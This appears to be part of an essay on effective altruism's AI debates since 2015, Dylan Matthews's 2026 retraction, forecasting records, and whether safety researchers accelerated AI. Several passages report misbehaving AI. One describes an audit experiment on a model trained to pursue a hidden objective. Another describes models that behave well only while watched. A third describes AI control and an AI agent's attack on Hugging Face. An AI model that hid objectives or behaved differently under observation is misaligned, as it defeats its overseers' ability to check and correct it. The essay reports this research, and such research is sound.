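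This is a good argument against rejecting a cause because it looks silly or attracts the wrong sort of people. It has less force against Matthews's complaint that people had made up the probabilities. A campaigner can count how many chickens a company has let out of cages. Kaufman thought that humans mattered much more than animals, yet he grouped work on animals with work on poverty because both help someone now and both could have good feedback. So there is a principled reason to accept work on chickens but not on AI, which is that nobody could find out in 2015 whether the AI work had failed. A sceptic about animals could reply that work on chickens also relies on guesswork, since no experiment will show how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a child's.

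### Welcome, but how much room?

Matthews doesn't seem to have asked anyone to leave the movement. Even Alexander described him as worried that existential risk would draw effort away from causes like animal rights, which is a complaint about attention and money. The defenders mostly argued against a harsher view, that the movement should disown its members focused on AI risk.

Members who spend their own money can easily tolerate each other's causes, but an organisation with one budget, one website and one main stage has to choose among them. Alexander accepted one limit on this tolerance. He wrote that existential risk wasn't the most useful public face for effective altruism, and that even Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed. But the organisers of the conference at Google had given AI the event's best-known panel, with Musk on stage and a Vox reporter in the building. People who wanted AI safety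 to stay in the movement could reasonably have objected to that.

The "big tent" slogan came back in May 2022, three months before the publication of MacAskill's book on the long-term future. In *"Big tent" effective altruism is very important (particularly right now)*, Freeman (2022) expected a burst of publicity and warned that first impressions would be hard to change. Freeman wanted effective altruists to show the variety of their views and to present the movement as a question, as Kaufman had. People had used the idea of a big tent to protect AI risk in 2015, but by 2022 those with other priorities needed it more.

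### The press after 2015

The article had one practical effect, if Matthews is right that the organisers changed their press rules because of it. EA Global's *Attendee Guide* (2022) for San Francisco that July confirms that the rules were stricter by then. The organisers told about 1,500 attendees that a few journalists would be there, and that talks and informal conversations were off the record unless somebody agreed to an interview. They also advised attendees to avoid off-the-cuff interviews and not to speak for the whole movement.

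The organisers gave no reason for the rule and didn't mention 2015, so we have only Matthews's word for its link with the Vox article. The link is plausible, but effective altruists had other reasons to be cautious. In the comments on *Revisiting EA's media policy*, one of them remembers a reporter interviewing several people in Seattle in 2014 or 2015 for an article about young philanthropists. As the commenter recalls it, the published article condemned young people for caring about poverty abroad instead of the opera.

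A drawback of the rule is that it would have stopped Matthews from quoting the people who called poverty a "rounding error" in conversation, unless they had agreed to an interview. The public would probably never have heard the remark, and the Centre's staff would have had no reason to disown it. A critic could still have written about a panel like Musk's, because the organisers filmed the talks in the main theatres and normally put them on YouTube.

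Effective altruists argued about this trade-off in 2023, after the Centre admitted a journalist who had criticised the movement to a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Bad Things Are Bad*, a thread on the movement's forum, an attendee called Keller complained that nobody had clearly warned the guests. An organiser answered that the attendee guide had mentioned journalists, and another reader pointed out that the mention was on page nine. One commenter suspected that hostile reporters make people speak less frankly, and so make criticism worse. In the earlier discussion of media policy, someone had the opposite impression, that the least accurate articles came from writers who had interviewed nobody. Another proposed, half joking, that effective altruists decide whether to accept each interview request by tossing a coin, then compare the results.

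Keller added that it would be deeply concerning if the organisers ever shut Matthews out for his report, which they had not done. In *Future Perfect*, a talk about the Vox section of that name, Piper remembers Matthews at EA Global in San Francisco in 2018, telling people that Vox had a Rockefeller Foundation grant for a new kind of journalism. By 2026 Matthews was working for Coefficient Giving.

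## Has the progress of AI refuted the critics?

On 15 April 2026, Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the movement's forum, that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" about AI in 2015. By then he had left journalism for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work.

### What Matthews took back

He had changed his mind gradually. In *Journalism in the age of AI (with Dylan Matthews)* (2023), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast that Spencer Greenberg recorded with him at an effective altruism conference in New York, he was willing to discuss whether a superintelligence would bother to keep people alive. But he complained that nobody could check theories about power-seeking machines against reality, and he preferred imperfect historical parallels. A book on why genocide isn't more common gave him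 some comfort by concluding that mass killing has drawbacks for the perpetrators and that striking a bargain is often easier. Greenberg replied that these considerations matter much less when one side can crush the other as easily as people crush ants.

In the 2026 essay, Matthews blames his mistake on two habits. One was trusting mainstream institutions to notice a real danger. He assumed that if AI were about to change everything, computer scientists would issue joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would prepare for a shock. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, or have less reason to try. Most computer scientists did not expect deep learning to get this far, and COVID showed how unprepared businesses were for rapid change. He is a little hard on the computer scientists, since Russell had drafted his open letter before the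 conference, though it asked for research and did not raise much alarm.

The other habit was a distaste for anything that sounded like futurism. Matthews saw himself as a "grumpy empiricist". He could think about self-driving cars, because companies were already testing them, but a machine that outsmarted people required too many leaps of imagination. He still thinks such speculation often fails, citing the poor record of the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, but says it worked "shockingly well" for AI.

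Both habits are sensible most of the time. Someone who had dropped them in 2015 would have been right about AI, but would also have believed many predictions that did not come true. Matthews responds by placing more trust in one community, rather than in futurists in general. He points out that two of its members, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, and that their errors were mostly underestimates of how much AI companies would earn. He remains extremely sceptical when people from this community predict economic growth of 30 per cent a year, but he no longer dismisses them.

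Matthews also names three people he met at Google in 2015. Chris Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and went on to co-found Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, now shapes the personality of Anthropic's model, Claude. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research. But Matthews doesn't remember everyone he talked to that weekend, and after eleven years he is most likely to remember the people who became well known. He also acknowledges that Askell and Shlegeris hadn't yet moved to AI safety full-time. A fairer test of the community's foresight would include everyone who made a prediction about AI at the conference, however obscure they are now.

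His job gives him a reason to speak well of AI safety. That matters little for his main admission, since anyone can check what AI can do, but it matters more for his judgment that these three people did "incredibly impactful work", which is much harder to check.

### The doubts of 2015 and the AI of 2026

Others besides Matthews expected too little of AI. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, was more bullish than most forecasters, but even his predictions were often too low.

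| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes four times out of five | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
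| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | apparently September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a survey in December 2024, which gave the Millennium Prize problems as examples. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public did worst, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders, whom many people suspected of hype, were only slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

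This settles Matthews's doubt about whether machines could match people at demanding mental work, at least in mathematics. His suggestion that AI might remain a tool also looks less plausible now, because people give AI agents long tasks to carry out on their own. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a blog post by henryaj replying to Matthews, describes an attack by such an agent on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish the victim from an attacker and blocked the request. The company used a freely downloadable model instead.

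Carey predicted that AI would be able to break into computers. But somebody presumably sent the agent to attack Hugging Face, so the incident doesn't show that a machine could take power from everyone. AI also hasn't transformed daily life as much as one might expect from its test scores. Todd notes that it has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected.

Matthews's question about what "friendly" means has at least received a long answer. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, with Askell as lead author, that explains how the company wants the model to behave and why. Carey had nothing comparable to offer in 2015. But writing down good values is still easier than ensuring that a model keeps them when it is much more capable than the people checking it.

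People who took AI seriously also made mistakes about it. In his history *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, recalls that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and the safety researcher Jan Leike expected human-level AI to have arrived by now. Ngo also thinks AI's progress has been closer to the gradual improvement that the researcher Paul Christiano expected than to the much more sudden leap that Yudkowsky expected.

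Kaufman warned that researchers might prove the wrong theorems, and whether they did depends partly on the form AI takes. MIRI studied the abstract theory of intelligent agents, but companies reached today's systems by training ever larger neural networks, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo still hopes that theory like MIRI's will help to control neural networks. A donor who gave to MIRI in 2015 can claim to have been right about the problem, but cannot yet claim that MIRI was working on the right solution.

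### What the retraction leaves alone

Matthews says his error was to dismiss the possibility that AI would be hugely important, not to disagree with the people he met about exactly how dangerous it was or how it ranked against other causes. They disagreed about these questions among themselves. He doesn't withdraw his complaints about invented probabilities, the movement's narrow membership or its fondness for meta-charity.

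AI's progress has even less bearing on the political objections. The respondents in Boston Review argued about aid, governments and the voices of the poor, and a language model's score in mathematics isn't evidence of whether foreign charities weaken a health ministry. Srinivasan's joke about a robot apocalypse seems less funny now, but her complaint that effective altruists don't try to understand power never depended on AI being weak. If anything, the complaint is more relevant when a few companies control a technology this capable.

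Being right about the danger of AI is only part of the case for donating to safety research. Suppose a donor in 2015 thought AI had a 10 per cent chance of becoming dangerously powerful. If the donor then learned that it certainly would, the expected benefit of useful research would be ten times as large, but so would the expected harm of research that backfires.

Readers of Matthews's essay on the forum also argued about how powerful AI affects the case for bed nets. One pointed out that nets look much worse if AI kills everyone within a few years. Another objected that a net lasts only about three years, so the world needn't last much longer than that for the net to be useful. A third explained that the usual estimates assume that the children who sleep under the nets will live full lives and earn more for 40 years. The third reader was right about the estimates, but a 10 per cent chance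 that everybody dies soon would reduce a net's value by only roughly a tenth, far less than the existing uncertainty about the cost of saving a life.

### Has safety research made a difference?

The most sceptical of these readers had thought AI a "nothingburger" and now admitted to having been wrong about it, but still doubted that the AI safety community had changed much. The film *2001* had introduced people to a murderous computer in 1968, long before MIRI existed. Companies need reliable products and their customers don't want a black box, so they would have paid for much of the research anyway. The reader couldn't name a breakthrough by MIRI in 25 years or by Redwood in five, and thought it easy to believe that effective altruists would have done more good by sticking to malaria nets and caged hens. (The reader also confessed to knowing little about what safety researchers do.)

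A defender replied that effective altruists had helped to staff government AI safety institutes, set up independent groups that test models, and train new researchers. The defender added that Redwood had pioneered "AI control", the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to misbehave. Another reader objected that this list was no answer to the sceptic, because an institute can be well staffed without making anybody safer. The defender thought it reasonable to cite intermediate steps, since AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster that anyone could have prevented. That excuses the lack of better evidence, but it also means nobody can yet tell whether these steps will make anybody safer.

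In one experiment with a more definite result, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and then asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages as an outside customer would, failed. Some of the successful teams used an interpretability tool, while one that wasn't allowed to use it searched the training data instead, so the tool was helpful but not essential.

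The sceptic compared this to killing cancer cells in a petri dish, which is easy and provides little evidence about how to cure a patient. Even so, the experiment gave researchers some feedback, which Kaufman had said AI safety lacked. Because the researchers had planted the objective themselves, they could tell which teams had found it and which methods had worked. They still don't know whether those methods would uncover an objective that nobody planted, in a model clever enough to hide it.

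It is also unclear how much of this progress required effective altruists. Companies have a commercial reason to stop a model from insulting customers or inventing facts. They have less reason to pay for ways to detect a model that behaves well only while it is being watched, since customers wouldn't notice. If donors and idealistic researchers made a difference, it was probably in that kind of detection work.

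### Did people who feared AI help to build it?

In 2015 Matthews also worried that efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe might make one more likely. He doesn't return to this worry in his retraction, although some of the achievements he now admires are part of the evidence for it. Olah helped found one of the companies racing to build more powerful AI, and Askell helps make that company's product pleasant to use.

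Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accuses people who warn of extinction of doing their best to accelerate AI. Some insiders say much the same. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a LessWrong participant who says that ideas from these communities played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The participant would feel better about a world without any of the three, but was quite unsure. The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog, accepted this history but congratulated the movements on their influence.

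henryaj compares AI safety researchers to scientists who are right that viruses are dangerous, make them more dangerous in order to study them, and may thereby start a pandemic. The essay gives two main examples. Christiano and Amodei helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which commercial chatbots came to rely on. A small group of effective altruists also worked out early "scaling laws", which describe how predictably a language model improves when its developers make it larger. Companies could then spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model with much less risk of wasting the money.

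Ngo follows the same people through three companies:

- At OpenAI, Amodei argued for larger language models partly so that people could discuss human values with them. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips, at a time when academic laboratories felt lucky to have ten. Safety researchers also worked on WebGPT, which looked things up online, on the theory that this would make a model more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web".
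- At DeepMind, the leaders thought an AI would have to learn from something like a body in a world, and they paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI in 2019 and persuaded colleagues to take language seriously. In 2020 he helped to start the company's first large language model, and then led work on training its successor with human feedback.
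- At Anthropic, the first paper described a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo finds this absurd, because the researchers were creating the kind of system that they then had to make safe.

Ngo isn't neutral, since he worked at two of the companies and now regrets having been too willing to believe Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Others dispute parts of his account. Christiano argues that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations, without human feedback. Ngo replies that in OpenAI's own tests, people preferred a small model trained with feedback to a model more than a hundred times its size that was trained on examples. A critic of that comparison notes that the small model had been trained to please the same people who judged it. After seeing further evidence, Ngo also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been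 unwilling to hold back the paper on scaling laws.

The people worried about AI didn't build it alone. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever were mainly responsible for GPT-1, and Sutskever was keen to make it larger. So the history supports the claim that safety researchers sped up AI development, but not that they caused it.

### The reasons for taking part

Those who joined the companies gave several reasons, including that nobody can study the dangers of a powerful model without having one. Irving's team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions, so they decided to "just make the language models stronger". The experiment with the hidden objective supports this reasoning, because nobody could have run it in 2015. But a researcher can use the same reasoning to justify building each new model, so it doesn't help anyone decide when to stop.

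Another reason was that somebody else would build powerful AI anyway, so it was better for careful people to lead. Ngo answers that the most likely "somebody else" was usually another group worried about safety and reasoning the same way. Like the donors who each buy bed nets because they don't expect the others to fund a campaign, these groups might all have preferred to slow down together.

Nobody knows how soon AI would have arrived without them. The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers and unusual ideology, could have started the race to build enormous models. Ngo disagrees, because computing kept getting cheaper and he thinks others would eventually have built such models. That could still have taken several years. Google invented the transformer, but its leaders committed large sums to catching up only after ChatGPT alarmed them.

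A subtler argument for speed concerned an "overhang". If researchers hold back while computers improve, somebody may later use all the spare computing power at once, and AI will leap ahead before anyone is ready. On this view, steady progress now is safer. Ngo objects that people used the argument to defend speeding up almost everything, from algorithms to investment, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. Many assumed the limit would be the supply of chips. Altman made the argument to Ngo in person, and Ngo later learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

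Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI a grant and received a seat on its board. A defender on the movement's forum thinks the grant bought useful influence for little money, but concedes that it may have acted as an endorsement and encouraged effective altruists to work there. For a charity, the grant is a far more direct link to the AI race than a donation to MIRI, which began keeping its research private by default because it feared helping others build powerful AI.

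The harm from speeding up AI depends partly on which years were lost. AI safety was a tiny field in 2015 and has far more money now. If AI arrived two years sooner because the quiet period ended sooner, researchers lost little. A race between companies is worse, because it shortens the period in which researchers have both money and realistic systems to study. Anthropic deserves some credit for holding back an early version of Claude that it had before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it later joined the race at full speed. Ngo isn't confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, but he is confident that people who so often achieve the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power.

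Another defence is that the AI companies' success could pay for bed nets. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which one reader of Matthews's essay valued at about $37.8 billion. Even a tenth of that would help the global poor enormously, and would partly answer Matthews's old fear that AI would crowd them out. But the money depends on Anthropic thriving in the race that its critics want to stop, so the defence will persuade only people who already think humanity can survive the race.

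Researchers who held back are easy to overlook. In the comments on Ngo's essay, a member of a research group in Prague recalls that in early 2023 the group discussed letting language models write out their reasoning before answering, and other ways to make them better at long tasks. The group thought these ideas would speed up AI, so it published nothing about them and continued its theoretical work. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken", the commenter wrote. If some of the people Matthews met in 2015 made the same choice, he would have had little reason to remember their names.
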